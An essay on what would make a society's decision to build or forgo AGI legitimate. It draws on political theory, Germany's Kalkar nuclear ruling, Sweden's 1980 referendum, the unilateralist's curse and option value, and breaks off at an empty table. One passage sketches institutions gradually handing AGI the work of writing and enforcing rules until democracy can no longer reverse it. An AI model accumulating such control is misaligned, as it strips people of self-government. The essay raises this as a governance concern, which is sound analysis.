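# Legitimate procedures for a society-wide decision to build or forgo a transformative technology

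## The decision and what would make it legitimate

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change the economy, politics or safety of a whole society. Nuclear power was one, and several countries voted on whether to have it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, now raises the same question. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) ask whether democracies should even allow the pursuit of AGI.

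Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. The public debate about AI, they observe, has concerned guardrails: rules that limit the harm a system does while companies go on developing it. Guardrails take for granted that someone will build the technology. Lazar and Pascal think them necessary, but want something that comes before them, a "democratic greenlight", by which they mean an explicit decision by the public that it wants AGI. They deny that AGI is inevitable and cite human cloning as a development that people chose to hold back. As they see it, a few people at very few companies are making the choice for everybody else, and a board of directors cannot represent the societies that AGI would transform. (The essay's cover bears the date March 2023, but the text looks back on that year. An earlier version,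 *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, came out in February 2024, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's most advanced model.)

Even if the public said yes, Lazar and Pascal's distinction between democratic inputs and democratic control would still matter. A company that invites the public's views still sets the agenda and chooses where to accept those views. The public interest will sometimes conflict with the return on investment, for example over where training data comes from. Lazar and Pascal expect the return to take priority, whatever the company's legal structure, because tens of billions of dollars have already been invested. They propose close democratic oversight of private research and a publicly funded programme that answers only to the public interest.

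One reason the prior question seldom comes up may be how AI companies talk about the future. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two 2024 essays, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Barkett reads both as presenting AGI as the next stage of human history, so that a slower path, or one under other institutions, never comes up for debate. As Barkett grants, a close reading of two essays cannot establish how readers interpreted them, and many people have since argued for the missing alternatives. In late 2025 tens of thousands signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks) until there is scientific consensus that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation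 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines a treaty to carry out such a ban.

### Why this decision needs authorization

A liberal society does not normally hold a vote before somebody invents something. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) consider a related objection to collective decisions, from the tradition of Locke and Mill, that people should make their own choices so long as they harm nobody else. They accept this for most decisions, but argue that the case for deciding together grows stronger when burdens or benefits fall on third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. AGI as Lazar and Pascal describe it would meet all of these conditions.

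The decision might also be irreversible, meaning that later voters could not undo its effects without unacceptable sacrifice. An ordinary tax law is reversible because the next parliament can repeal it. Lazar and Pascal worry that AGI could have irreversible effects even if it never turns against anyone. A system better than most people at cognitive work would probably also be better at writing and enforcing rules. Clubs, employers and government agencies would have good reason to hand it those jobs, then to let it choose which tasks to take on, and eventually to let it set their priorities. Human supervisors would not reliably stop this process, because people do badly when a machine does the work and they must step in only at critical moments. This is a prediction, and voters could in principle stop the process at any step. But a society that had completed it might no longer have a working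 democracy with which to reverse it.

Authorization is a decision, by a body entitled to make it, that permits or forbids an act. Neither good advice nor openness amounts to authorization. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) discusses the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026 to shape the values of its model Claude. Abiri praises the company's candour and seriousness, but argues that publishing the document does not make the company accountable to the people the document governs. "Public buy-in" is not authorization either, because it describes a state of opinion without specifying who would establish that it exists and who would then lift the ban. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses the distinction to grade AI governance. Its top grade goes to arrangements that rest on a deliberative legislative process with publicly stated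 reasons, and its bottom grade, "failing", goes to private actors who exercise something close to governmental authority with no democratic authorization.

### The right to decide and the belief in it

"Legitimacy" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Normative legitimacy is the right of a body or procedure to decide for others. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among those affected that a body made its decision rightfully and that they should accept it. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) calls the second kind "sociological" legitimacy, and points out that people who argue about the World Trade Organization's legitimacy usually disagree about whether it has the right to rule, not about what anyone believes.

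Citizens can believe that a state has the right to govern when it does not, as when a majority persecutes a minority by democratic means. Most citizens may sincerely think that the vote settled the matter, but Buchanan and Keohane hold that the democratic process does not make such a state immune from sanctions, or even from intervention. A loss of trust also doesn't establish whether an institution has lost its right to govern. Average trust in the European Union, for example, fell from 57 to 33 percent between September 2007 and the end of 2012, according to figures in *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014).

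Good performance does not guarantee acceptance either. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives the example of social media platforms, which gave far more people the means to speak and organise. The public still came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules. This example is about whether people believe an institution is legitimate, and a company could cynically conclude that it needs better public relations. It is harder to use public relations to settle the normative question of whether the institution is in fact legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people have a reason to comply with a legitimate institution's rules, or at least not to obstruct them, whether or not they like a particular rule. People who lose a vote on AGI would need this kind of reason.

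### Participation, process and results

Most later work on legitimacy builds on a distinction that the political scientist Fritz Scharpf draws in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003). A government earns input legitimacy by responding to what the governed want, and output legitimacy by solving their common problems effectively. Scharpf links these to Lincoln's phrases, government "by the people" and "for the people", respectively.

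Input and output legitimacy each have known weaknesses. On the input side, majority rule needs a group whose members accept one another as a single political community, and voters who give some thought to the common good. Scharpf notes that election campaigns are a poor setting for finding out what is true. On the output side, constitutions use courts, independent agencies and veto points to protect people from bad government, but every added veto makes it harder to act at all, including against a real danger.

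Scharpf's account also explains why a decision about AGI would need more legitimacy than most. He argues that legitimacy gets people to comply with policies that go against their own interests, even when they could easily evade them. The more a policy affects life, liberty, property or deeply held values, the stronger the justification it needs. Technical standards for traded goods need little justification, while a decision to build AGI, or to deny everyone its benefits, would need among the strongest.

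In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added a third source, throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process that turns the public's demands into policy. The process must be efficient, transparent to outsiders and open to all the affected interests, not only the best organised, and decision-makers must answer for what they do. Schmidt thinks that good results can partly make up for thin participation, and the reverse, although Scharpf doubts that either could fully replace the other. A fair process can't make up for poor results or thin participation, but a corrupt or biased one casts doubt on both the results and the participation. The parts of throughput can also conflict. Schmidt and Wood warn in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019) that a consultation may become less fair by becoming more open if it lets in a great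 many participants of one kind, such as businesses.

Irreversibility changes this balance. Governments usually earn output legitimacy over time, because voters see the results and keep or change the policy. Nobody can see the results of AGI before deciding whether to build it, and afterwards it may be too late to use what they learn. Output legitimacy is therefore a forecast when the decision is made. The decision's legitimacy has to depend more on participation and process, and the process has to include an honest account of how uncertain the forecast is. Schmidt and Wood reach a related conclusion about the EU, where they find throughput indispensable partly because policy results are hard to determine in the short term.

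### When the decision crosses borders

A country that forgoes AGI gains little safety if its neighbour builds it, so a lasting decision would probably need an international body to administer it. Buchanan and Keohane ask what would give such a body the right to rule, and begin by rejecting some familiar answers. The consent of states is not enough, because many governments are undemocratic and abuse their citizens, and a government without legitimacy cannot confer it on another body. The consent of democratic states is worth more, but weak countries often have little choice but to join an organisation like the WTO, which makes their consent less than voluntary, and officials at the end of a long chain of delegation make many of the decisions. Relying on democratic states also leaves most people out, since just over a quarter of humanity lives in electoral or liberal democracies, according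 to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. A global vote would require a world public and world institutions that do not exist.

Buchanan and Keohane instead propose, "for the time being", a standard with several parts. An international body should have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. It must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would significantly exceed, and it should keep to its own stated procedures and goals. They weigh these substantive tests together, so a body can fall short on one and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough.

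The test of benefit is hard to apply to AGI, because someone who expects AGI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to kill everyone will never agree on whether a body that blocks it does any good. Buchanan and Keohane anticipate disagreement this deep, though not about AI, and their response is the most useful part of the standard. The institution must release the information outsiders need to judge it, give public reasons for its more controversial policies, and let critics challenge even the terms of its accountability. If it persistently refuses, Buchanan and Keohane would presume it illegitimate, much as a buyer suspects a used car when the seller won't let a mechanic look at it.

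### The available procedures

Countries usually permit or forbid a technology through ordinary legislation. Elected representatives pass a law that binds everyone in the country until a later majority repeals it. The legitimacy of this procedure comes mainly from input, through elections, while courts and other checks add some protection on the output side.

In a referendum, eligible voters answer a question themselves. The constitution or the law that called the vote determines whether the result binds the government or only advises it. Referendums rely on input for their legitimacy more than any other procedure does.

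A citizens' assembly is a body of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The recommendations are binding only if the authority that commissioned the assembly has agreed to follow them. Because most of the public takes no part, an assembly's legitimacy comes mainly from the quality of its process (throughput), although selection by lot gives it some claim to resemble the population.

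An expert commission is a group of appointed specialists who write advisory reports on facts, risks or ethics. The case for heeding it rests on output, meaning the expectation that governments choose better when they listen to people who understand the subject.

A state binds itself to a treaty it has signed by ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament and in some countries after a referendum. The treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Ratification has indirect input legitimacy, which comes through national institutions, and is also justified by the treaty's results. Scharpf argues that no party to a negotiation can expect its ideal outcome, and that voters can reasonably ask only whether the treaty is better than no agreement.

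### From advice to binding decision

The same procedure can have very different amounts of power. Ovadya and colleagues rank these amounts in a framework called the Democracy Levels, modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. The levels start from a "unilateral authority", such as a company or a regulator, that can decide without anyone's approval, and rise as more of that power passes to a democratic process.

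| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the authority, which chooses the question and interprets the answer |
| L2 | Produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it in a way fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Takes a binding decision within its remit, as far as this is feasible |
| L4 | Takes binding decisions, and starts automatically when a stated condition arises |
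| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes |

An experiment at Anthropic shows how much the level matters. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans, a roughly representative sample, to contribute principles for an AI model. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own, and a research model trained on it showed less bias while doing equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Ovadya and colleagues place the exercise at L1 because Anthropic decided what to do with the answers. They note that the same process could have reached L3 if the company had made a binding commitment to adopt the result. Anthropic did use one clause in training a deployed model, but Abiri criticizes its 2026 constitution for never mentioning the experiment.

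A process can reach a high level without being a good one. Meta's Oversight Board rules on individual posts at L4, but it wasn't designed to represent the public. The company's Community Forums are meant to be representative, but they only inform its policies, which is L1. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately, using criteria such as whether participants are well informed and whether the process can withstand manipulation. They warn against binding anyone to the results of a process that fails this assessment.

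The levels also make Lazar and Pascal's distinction between inputs and control more precise. Even at L3, the authority can choose when to hold a process and what to ask. For example, a company could carry out binding public decisions about how its model discusses politics without ever letting the public vote on whether to build the next model.

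## Who is entitled to decide

Before the public can make the decision about AGI, somebody has to settle who counts as the public. It could be the citizens of the country where the company building it has its offices, the citizens of every country, or some larger group that includes people who are not yet born. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Most of them start from either the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it or the view that only the people who must obey the resulting law should.

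### Affected by the decision or subject to the law

The all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, is old. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) quotes a maxim from Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Its modern example comes from a Neal Stephenson novel in which a Texas billionaire fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms, but foreigners have no democratic way to stop him. Under the principle, people in all these regions should have a say.

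Whom a decision affects can depend on its outcome, so nobody can draw up the list of voters without already knowing the result. If a town votes to dam a river, the farmers downstream lose their water and should have had a vote, but if it votes against the dam, they lose nothing and apparently had no claim to one. In *Democratically Binding*, the philosopher Robert Goodin (2011) avoids this problem by including everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. That is nearly everyone on Earth for nearly every decision, so his principle leads to one worldwide electorate that votes on everything. He argues that including people who turn out to have no stake does no harm, because people who vote only on their interests would then vote at random. He grants that a world electorate may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable while people have so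 little sympathy for strangers.

Many theorists credit Robert Dahl with the modern version of the all-affected principle, which says that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. He called it very likely the best general principle of inclusion, but its implications troubled him. For example, people who pay more tax have more at stake in a budget, so perhaps they should get more votes. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, examine several ways to weight votes. One makes a person's voting weight proportional to their stake in the decision. Another, which Goodin and Tanasoca proposed, gives everyone the same total voting power to spread over decisions as they like. Weighting would matter a lot for a nuclear reactor, because a family next door has more to lose than one 500 kilometres away, but much less for a technology that might kill everyone.

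The all-subjected principle holds that people whom a government forces to obey its laws are entitled to a share in making them. Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill University, argued in 2008 that border laws coerce the foreigners they keep out as well as the citizens inside. If so, the foreigners are entitled to a say too, and the principle fits existing countries less well than it first seems to. Abizadeh's *On the Demos and its Kin* (2012) concludes that the demos, the group entitled to rule itself, is "in principle unbounded". The principle therefore leads to much the same conclusion as its rival. Sarah Song takes this as a reason to doubt both, and argues on democratic grounds for keeping the boundaries of the territorial state.

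Voting cannot settle a dispute over who may vote. To hold a vote on whether Austrians may vote about a Czech reactor, someone must first decide whether Austrians may take part in that vote, and so on without end. Frederick Whelan, whom Goodin quotes in Bowman's collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), concluded that however well a community votes, earlier and "inescapably undemocratic decisions" fixed who belongs to it. Goodin replies that we can still criticize a community's boundary. Anyone who accepts existing communities as given has no democratic objection to a country where only one person in a thousand may vote.

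In practice, the electorates inherited from history will have to start the process, because criticizing their boundaries does not by itself create a better electorate. The question is then what they owe to people outside them.

### A reactor near the border

If a country builds a reactor a few kilometres from its border, an accident could make land on both sides uninhabitable. People across the border should have a say under the all-affected principle, but not under the usual reading of the all-subjected principle, because they are not subject to the law that licenses the reactor.

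European law mostly excludes neighbouring countries from a state's decision about nuclear power. Winter (2013) explains in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* that Germany was free to give up nuclear power, but it cannot impose its own safety standards on reactors in other member states if they meet the common European ones. He cites a 2009 judgment in a dispute between the province of Upper Austria and the Czech power company ČEZ. The common standards give neighbours some protection, and neighbours could have more influence without a vote. Fung and Gray count as influence both a right to speak and a duty on decision-makers to examine how their plans affect outsiders. Such influence may be enough for a reactor, because the danger falls with distance.

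Under the all-affected principle, a Kenyan has as good a claim to a say over AGI as a Californian, because the technology endangers everyone. Under the all-subjected principle, Kenyans get no vote on an American law that lets a company build AGI, because the law does not bind them. But if Lazar and Pascal are right that institutions would gradually hand AGI the job of writing and enforcing rules, Kenyans might become subject to it later, when a vote could no longer help them. Anyone who holds the all-subjected principle should therefore also count people who will foreseeably become subject to AGI through an irreversible decision. On that reading, both principles give everyone a claim, and the United States and China could not rightfully decide for the rest of the world.

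*Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of affectedness to AI, arguing that everyone whom AI systems affect is entitled to help govern them through methods such as local AI councils and public audits. These methods would suit decisions about a city's welfare software better than the decision whether to build AGI, because a local council cannot stop a project on another continent.

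### People who are not yet born

Future people cannot vote because they do not exist, so Goodin calls them "ontologically disenfranchised". Guardians already act for children and others who cannot speak for themselves, and this works tolerably well because parents know their children and care about them. Over centuries, both the knowledge and the care run out. If each person has two children and a new generation arrives every 30 years, as Goodin supposes, someone alive today would have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, 300 years from now. (Goodin prints 256, which is the figure for eight generations.) Nobody can feel like a parent to all of them. He therefore prefers legal duties towards the future, perhaps with a commissioner who can complain when the state breaches them. A majority could abolish the commissioner, but Goodin would call that undemocratic, however large the majority.

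In Bowman's collection, Gustaf Arrhenius considers "guardian angels" who would vote for future people. He finds that giving them votes turns some versions of the all-affected principle into total utilitarianism, the view that the best choice produces the largest sum of well-being. If humanity survives for long, future people would vastly outnumber the living, so their angels could win every vote. The angels would also have to guess whether AGI would help or harm the people they represent.

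Goodin also argues that each generation has an equal right to govern itself, so no generation may take that right from the next. He compares this to John Stuart Mill's view that respect for people's choices is no reason to let them sell themselves into slavery. This argument needs less guesswork than his other one, because it depends on whether people in 300 years will still be able to choose, not on what they will want. It counts against building AGI if AGI might leave people unable to govern themselves, and it would also count against a ban that nobody could repeal. An ordinary ban is different because a later parliament can lift it, although lifting it would not help people who had already died of a disease AGI might have cured.

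### The Kalkar decision

Because there is no world electorate, existing states will make the first decisions, and each must settle which of its institutions has the authority to make them. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave an unusually clear answer for nuclear power.

In December 1972 the authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder is a reactor that can produce more nuclear fuel than it uses, in the form of plutonium. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued and lost. On appeal, the higher administrative court in Münster considered the wider question of whether parliament had ever properly decided to allow this kind of reactor, and thought it had not. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, a summary of the court's 1977 ruling, records its view that the licensing clause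 violated the separation of powers and parliamentary democracy insofar as it covered fast breeders.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Constitutional Court disagreed about the clause but held that the executive needs a statute for any act that significantly affects citizens' freedom and equality. The legislature must also make the crucial decisions in such areas itself, rather than leave them to the administration. Whether a decision is crucial depends on its subject and on how deeply it affects basic rights. The decision whether to permit nuclear energy plainly qualified because of its far-reaching effects on citizens' freedom, equality and general living conditions. Only the legislature could therefore make it, not a ministry or, by implication, an electricity company.

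The judges rejected the idea that parliament has a monopoly on important decisions merely because voters elect it directly. Parliament could require precautions in line with "existing scientific knowledge and technology" and let officials work out what that meant from year to year, since rigid rules would soon be out of date and less safe. The court also declined to replace parliament's forecast with its own. The legislature bore the political responsibility and had to reconsider its original policy if unforeseen developments cast doubt on it. Four months later, the agenda of the Deutscher Bundestag's *125. Sitzung* (1978) included the reactor and a motion on a commission of inquiry.

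Parliament passed the test too easily. The judges held that the 1959 Atomic Energy Act already contained a decision in favour of fast breeders, and that parliament did not have to declare that it accepted their particular risks. By the same reasoning, a general law on AI might count as authorization for AGI even if parliament had never debated it. The Münster court's worry would apply more strongly in that case.

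The Kalkar judges also ruled that a licence did not require absolute certainty that no damage would occur. But the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the graver the possible harm, the lower that probability had to be. According to the German text quoted in Nuklearia's *Deutschland darf Kernenergie nicht willkürlich verbieten* (2018), a leaflet from a pro-nuclear association, the judges reasoned that demanding absolute certainty would rule out almost any state approval of technology. They held that uncertainties beyond the threshold of "practical reason" are inescapable and that all citizens must bear them.

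In 2010 the same court considered experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk?*, reports the court's standard that current scientific and technological knowledge must completely rule out a disaster "of apocalyptic magnitude". Under that standard, AGI would be hard to classify as a risk that citizens simply have to bear. Elon Musk has put the chance that AI kills everyone at 20 percent, according to Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has called it "probably non-negligible". These estimates are guesses, but leading developers take the danger seriously, so current knowledge does not rule it out.

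Parliament's permission did not guarantee that the reactor would run. Willy Marth's history *The Fast Breeder SNR 300* (1992) recounts that builders finished it in 1985, but the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power and refused the operating licence. The project ended in March 1991. Parliament could also still decide against nuclear power itself, and after the Fukushima accident it voted by 513 to 79 to speed up Germany's exit. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* held that Parliament could speed up the exit without any new findings about the danger, although some companies were owed compensation for their losses.

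### When one mistake is enough

The Kalkar doctrine governs how one country decides. But if ten countries or companies are each able to build a dangerous technology, one can go ahead even if the other nine refuse. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even when all the actors want what is best for the world and differ only in their estimates of the danger, because the most optimistic one then decides for everybody.

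Suppose a project is harmful, and each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe and proceeding. If the actors judge independently, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one proceeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten actors who are each wrong 10% of the time, that probability is 65%. If the technology becomes easier to build, the larger number of actors able to build it can offset most of the benefit of greater care. With a hundred actors who are each wrong only 1% of the time, the probability is still 63%.

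A veto for everyone creates the opposite problem. If a project is good and each of the ten actors has a 90% chance of approving it, all ten will approve it only 35% of the time (0.9^10), so vetoes would block nearly two thirds of good projects. Giving every country a veto over AGI would make a reckless decision very unlikely, but it would let one mistaken or self-interested government deny the benefits to everyone else.

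Both calculations assume that the actors err independently, which they probably would not, because AI companies read the same papers, hire from the same universities and may rely on the same safety tests. The table shows what happens if all ten make the same mistake in 5% of cases and err independently in the rest. Each actor is still wrong 10% of the time overall.

| Who must approve | Harmful project proceeds, independent errors | Harmful project proceeds, partly shared errors | Good project proceeds, independent errors | Good project proceeds, partly shared errors |
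|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 65% | 45% | almost 100% | 95% |
| At least six of ten | 0.01% | 5% | 99.8% | 95% |
| All ten | almost 0% | 5% | 35% | 55% |

Shared errors make the unilateralist's curse milder, but they also remove much of the protection that a joint decision offers. When errors are independent, a rule requiring six of ten voters to agree almost never lets a harmful project through. When errors are partly shared, it does so one time in twenty, and even requiring unanimity does no better, because nobody objects when everyone has made the same mistake. Adding people who use different evidence might fix this, but simply adding more voters would not.

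The actors also influence one another's decisions. A company that expects a rival to build AGI anyway has less reason to hold back, so competition can make each actor more likely to proceed. Restraint could spread too. If nine competent groups have studied a project and declined, the tenth should consider whether it has missed something. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg similarly recommend that an actor in this position defer to some extent to what the group would decide.

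### What a majority should leave alone

None of this means people should need permission for everything others dislike. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley distinguishes pluralist democracy, in which people with very different values share control of the government without forcing one way of life on each other, from "homogenizing" democracy, which imposes the majority's values on everybody. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim and votes on everything anyone builds. Muslims who want to buy land for a mosque would probably lose the vote. Masley sees the same mistake in the claim that nobody is asking for AI data centres, when about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots every day. If a quarter of the public likes a product, half hates it and the rest don't care, he thinks it should obviously still be allowed to exist.

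This is a good objection to much of what critics say about AI. The Truthdig article, for example, argues that the public would probably vote to end AI development if it could, and lists low-quality videos and human extinction among the reasons. Of these two, only the risk of extinction looks like grounds for stopping other people from using a chatbot they like.

But Masley does not extend the objection to grave risks. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons, and he counts existential risks that citizens "never signed up for" as a legitimate complaint against AI. Truthdig's comparison is a Toronto fertilizer company that announces a new compound that might explode and kill everyone in North America. One way to distinguish this from the mosque is to ask whether the project would harm the objectors even if they had never heard of it.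 The mosque would not, but the explosion would kill people in Chicago whether or not they had read the announcement.

But people disagree about what is dangerous. In Masley's example, the Catholic majority believes that the mosque belongs to a false religion that sends people to hell, which they consider a graver risk than any explosion. Masley also complains that opponents of data centres spread frightening stories about poisoned water and evacuated towns, most of which turn out to be unfounded. A sincere belief in danger therefore can't be enough to give the majority a veto. The majority should need evidence that people who do not share its values can check, and the veto should cover only the dangers that the evidence supports. For AI, that might justify requiring public permission to train a system that could plausibly endanger outsiders, while leaving people free to use existing chatbots.

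Refusing permission can also hurt people. A patient with an incurable disease might reasonably prefer that society risk building AGI, and a ban would override that preference. Under the all-affected principle, the patient's interest justifies a say in the decision, but it does not entitle the patient, or a company that promises a cure, to accept the risk on behalf of everyone else.

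## Setting the question and the default

Somebody has to write the question before anyone, whoever is entitled to decide, can answer it. In March 1980 Sweden held a national referendum on nuclear power, and all three options on the ballot would eventually have phased it out. Swedes never agreed on what they had decided, and their government is now preparing to build new reactors.

### Three options and no yes

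Nuclear power was not a political issue in Sweden until 1973. Vattenfall's *Opposition to nuclear power*, a history by the state-owned electricity company, traces the change to that year's Centre Party conference, where physicist and Nobel laureate Hannes Alfvén urged the audience to stop and think about nuclear power. Thorbjörn Fälldin, the party's leader, campaigned in the 1976 election on a promise to start no new reactors and to close the existing ones by 1985. He became prime minister but could not get his coalition partners to agree, and the government collapsed in October 1978.

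The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened five months later. It pushed every Swedish party into supporting a referendum, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sweden's vote for -- and against -- nuclear power*, a commentary from the week of the vote. Sweden then had six reactors running, which produced about a quarter of its electricity. Four more were waiting for fuel and two were under construction.

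The table lists the three options, which Swedes called "lines", with the translation and results from Bergenäs's *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out Policy*.

| | Backed by | Reactors allowed | When they would close | Other contents | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Conservatives | Up to twelve | No date | None of note | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | Social Democrats, Liberals | Up to twelve | No date | Public ownership of nuclear plants, energy saving, a tax on excess hydropower profits | 39.1% |
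| Line 3 | Centre Party, Christian Democrats, Communists | The six already running | Within ten years | Bans on uranium mining and reactor exports | 38.7% |

Turnout was 75.7%, and about 3% of voters cast blank ballots. Lines 1 and 2 shared most of their wording. Both would phase out nuclear power while taking account of "the need for electric power for the maintenance of employment and welfare". Nobody could vote to keep nuclear power, which Bergenäs considers a major flaw. None of the major parties wanted to keep it indefinitely, but some prominent Swedes did, including Hans Blix, a recent foreign minister.

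### Two readings of one result

Twelve days after the vote, the CIA memorandum *Sweden* (1980) reported that Swedes had accepted an expansion from six reactors to as many as twelve, by 58% to 39%. The 58% combines the votes for Lines 1 and 2. But one could just as well add all three lines and conclude that 97% of voters chose to end nuclear power.

Both sums are correct, but neither shows how many Swedes wanted to keep nuclear power for good. Line 2 also won only narrowly. If a quarter of one percent of voters had switched from it to Line 3, the strictest option, Line 3 would have come first, even though 58% would still have voted for twelve reactors. Line 2 was probably the best compromise, since most conservatives would presumably have preferred it to Line 3, and most opponents of nuclear power would have preferred it to Line 1. This is a guess, because the ballots did not record second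 choices.

In June 1980 parliament decided that all twelve reactors could run but that Sweden would phase them out by 2010, a year that no line in the referendum had mentioned. After the Chernobyl disaster, parliament scheduled the first two closures for 1995 and 1996, a decision that the energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, called "irrevocable". Her own party changed its policy two years later. Bergenäs quotes an estimate that an early phase-out would cost more than 200 billion kronor and eliminate between 50,000 and 100,000 jobs. In 1997 parliament dropped the 2010 deadline as well, but decided to close the two reactors at Barsebäck, which shut down in 1999 and 2005.

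The phase-out policy ended in February 2009, when a coalition that now included the Centre Party agreed to let companies replace old reactors with new ones at the same sites. Prime Minister Fredrik Reinfeldt said he did not feel bound by the referendum, because it had given no guidance on how to replace the electricity. By then 62% of Swedes supported nuclear power and 19% opposed it.

Sweden has since gone from permitting new reactors to paying for them. *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the state will take 60% of a company that plans three small reactors near the existing Ringhals plant, the first of which should start running in the mid-2030s. In late November 2026, four parties agreed to form a new government that would continue the expansion, according to *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (Cunnane, 2026).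 One of them, the Centre Party, led the political opposition to nuclear power in the 1970s.

### What a question must contain

The referendum did settle whether the unfinished reactors could start. Voters said yes, the government lifted the moratorium that had kept completed reactors idle, and all twelve eventually ran. Starting the reactors was a definite act, so everyone could tell whether the government had carried out that part of the result. The phase-out under Lines 1 and 2 had no date, and nobody had the job of judging how much electricity was needed for employment and welfare, so a government could postpone the phase-out for decades without clearly breaking a promise.

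A question can yield a mandate only if it specifies an act, a date or checkable condition, and who will do the checking. It needs an option for every position with substantial support, including any that embarrasses the government. It should also cover only one subject. A Swede who voted for Line 2 may have wanted twelve reactors, public ownership, or whatever the Social Democrats recommended. If there are three options, somebody should announce before the vote how the votes will determine the decision.

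Sweden could instead have asked voters separately whether the six unfinished reactors should start and whether every reactor should close by 2010 even if electricity became more expensive. Because the referendum was advisory, a majority for closure would not have bound parliament. But a government that wanted to keep the reactors would have had to either admit that it was overruling the voters or ask them again.

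Vague wording is politically useful because it lets people who disagree campaign together. That may be a good reason to keep a party manifesto vague, but it is a bad reason to keep a ballot vague, because the disagreement returns as soon as somebody has to act on the result. The CIA memorandum noted within two weeks that the vote had failed to remove nuclear power as a political issue, which was one of its aims.

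### What happens if nobody decides

Every procedure also has a default, which is what happens if no decision is reached. On 30 November 2026, for example, Sweden's parliament voted on whether Ulf Kristersson should remain prime minister. He won with 127 votes in favour, 158 against and 63 abstentions, because a candidate takes office unless at least 175 of the 349 members vote no, as Sveriges riksdag explains in *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister* (2026). He would have lost under a rule that required more yes votes than no votes.

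The default determines whether a technology is allowed while a decision is pending. In most countries a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, so the drug stays off the market while the regulator is undecided. Software has the opposite default, so lawmakers allow AGI if they cannot agree about it. Anyone who benefits from the default has a reason to prolong the argument, demand more studies or confuse the question.

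Sweden's moratorium was a third kind of default, a temporary one that kept the choice open while voters made up their minds. It cost money because finished reactors stood idle. Judging whether such a wait is worth the cost requires putting a value on keeping the choice open.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it. Someone who preserves it can still develop it later, but development can't be undone. They showed that a simple comparison of expected benefits therefore overstates the case for development, because it leaves out the lost chance to act on what people learn later. This holds even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open option value, or in this case quasi-option value.

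Suppose a technology has a 0.9 probability of turning out well, an outcome worth +100, and a 0.1 probability of causing an irreversible disaster, an outcome worth −800. Building it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 = 10. If the only choice were between building it now and never building it, a society that decided by expected value would build it.

Now suppose the society can wait, and that research during the delay reveals the truth with probability q. If the society learns that the technology is safe, it builds and gets 100. If it learns that the technology is dangerous, it does not build and gets 0. Learning the truth is therefore worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 on average. If the research reveals nothing, the society faces the same gamble as before, worth 10. Waiting is worth 10(1 − q) + 90q, or 10 + 80q, before subtracting the loss from the delay.

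If the delay cuts all values by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.9(10 + 80q). This exceeds 10 when q is greater than 1/72, or about 1.4%, so even a small chance of learning the truth justifies the wait. If the delay halves all values, q must exceed 12.5%.

These thresholds are a little generous to waiting, because cutting all values also makes the disaster smaller. Perhaps a delay would only reduce the benefit, and a disaster would be just as bad ten years later. The thresholds are then higher:

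| The delay costs | q must exceed, if all values shrink | q must exceed, if only the benefit shrinks |
|---|---|---|
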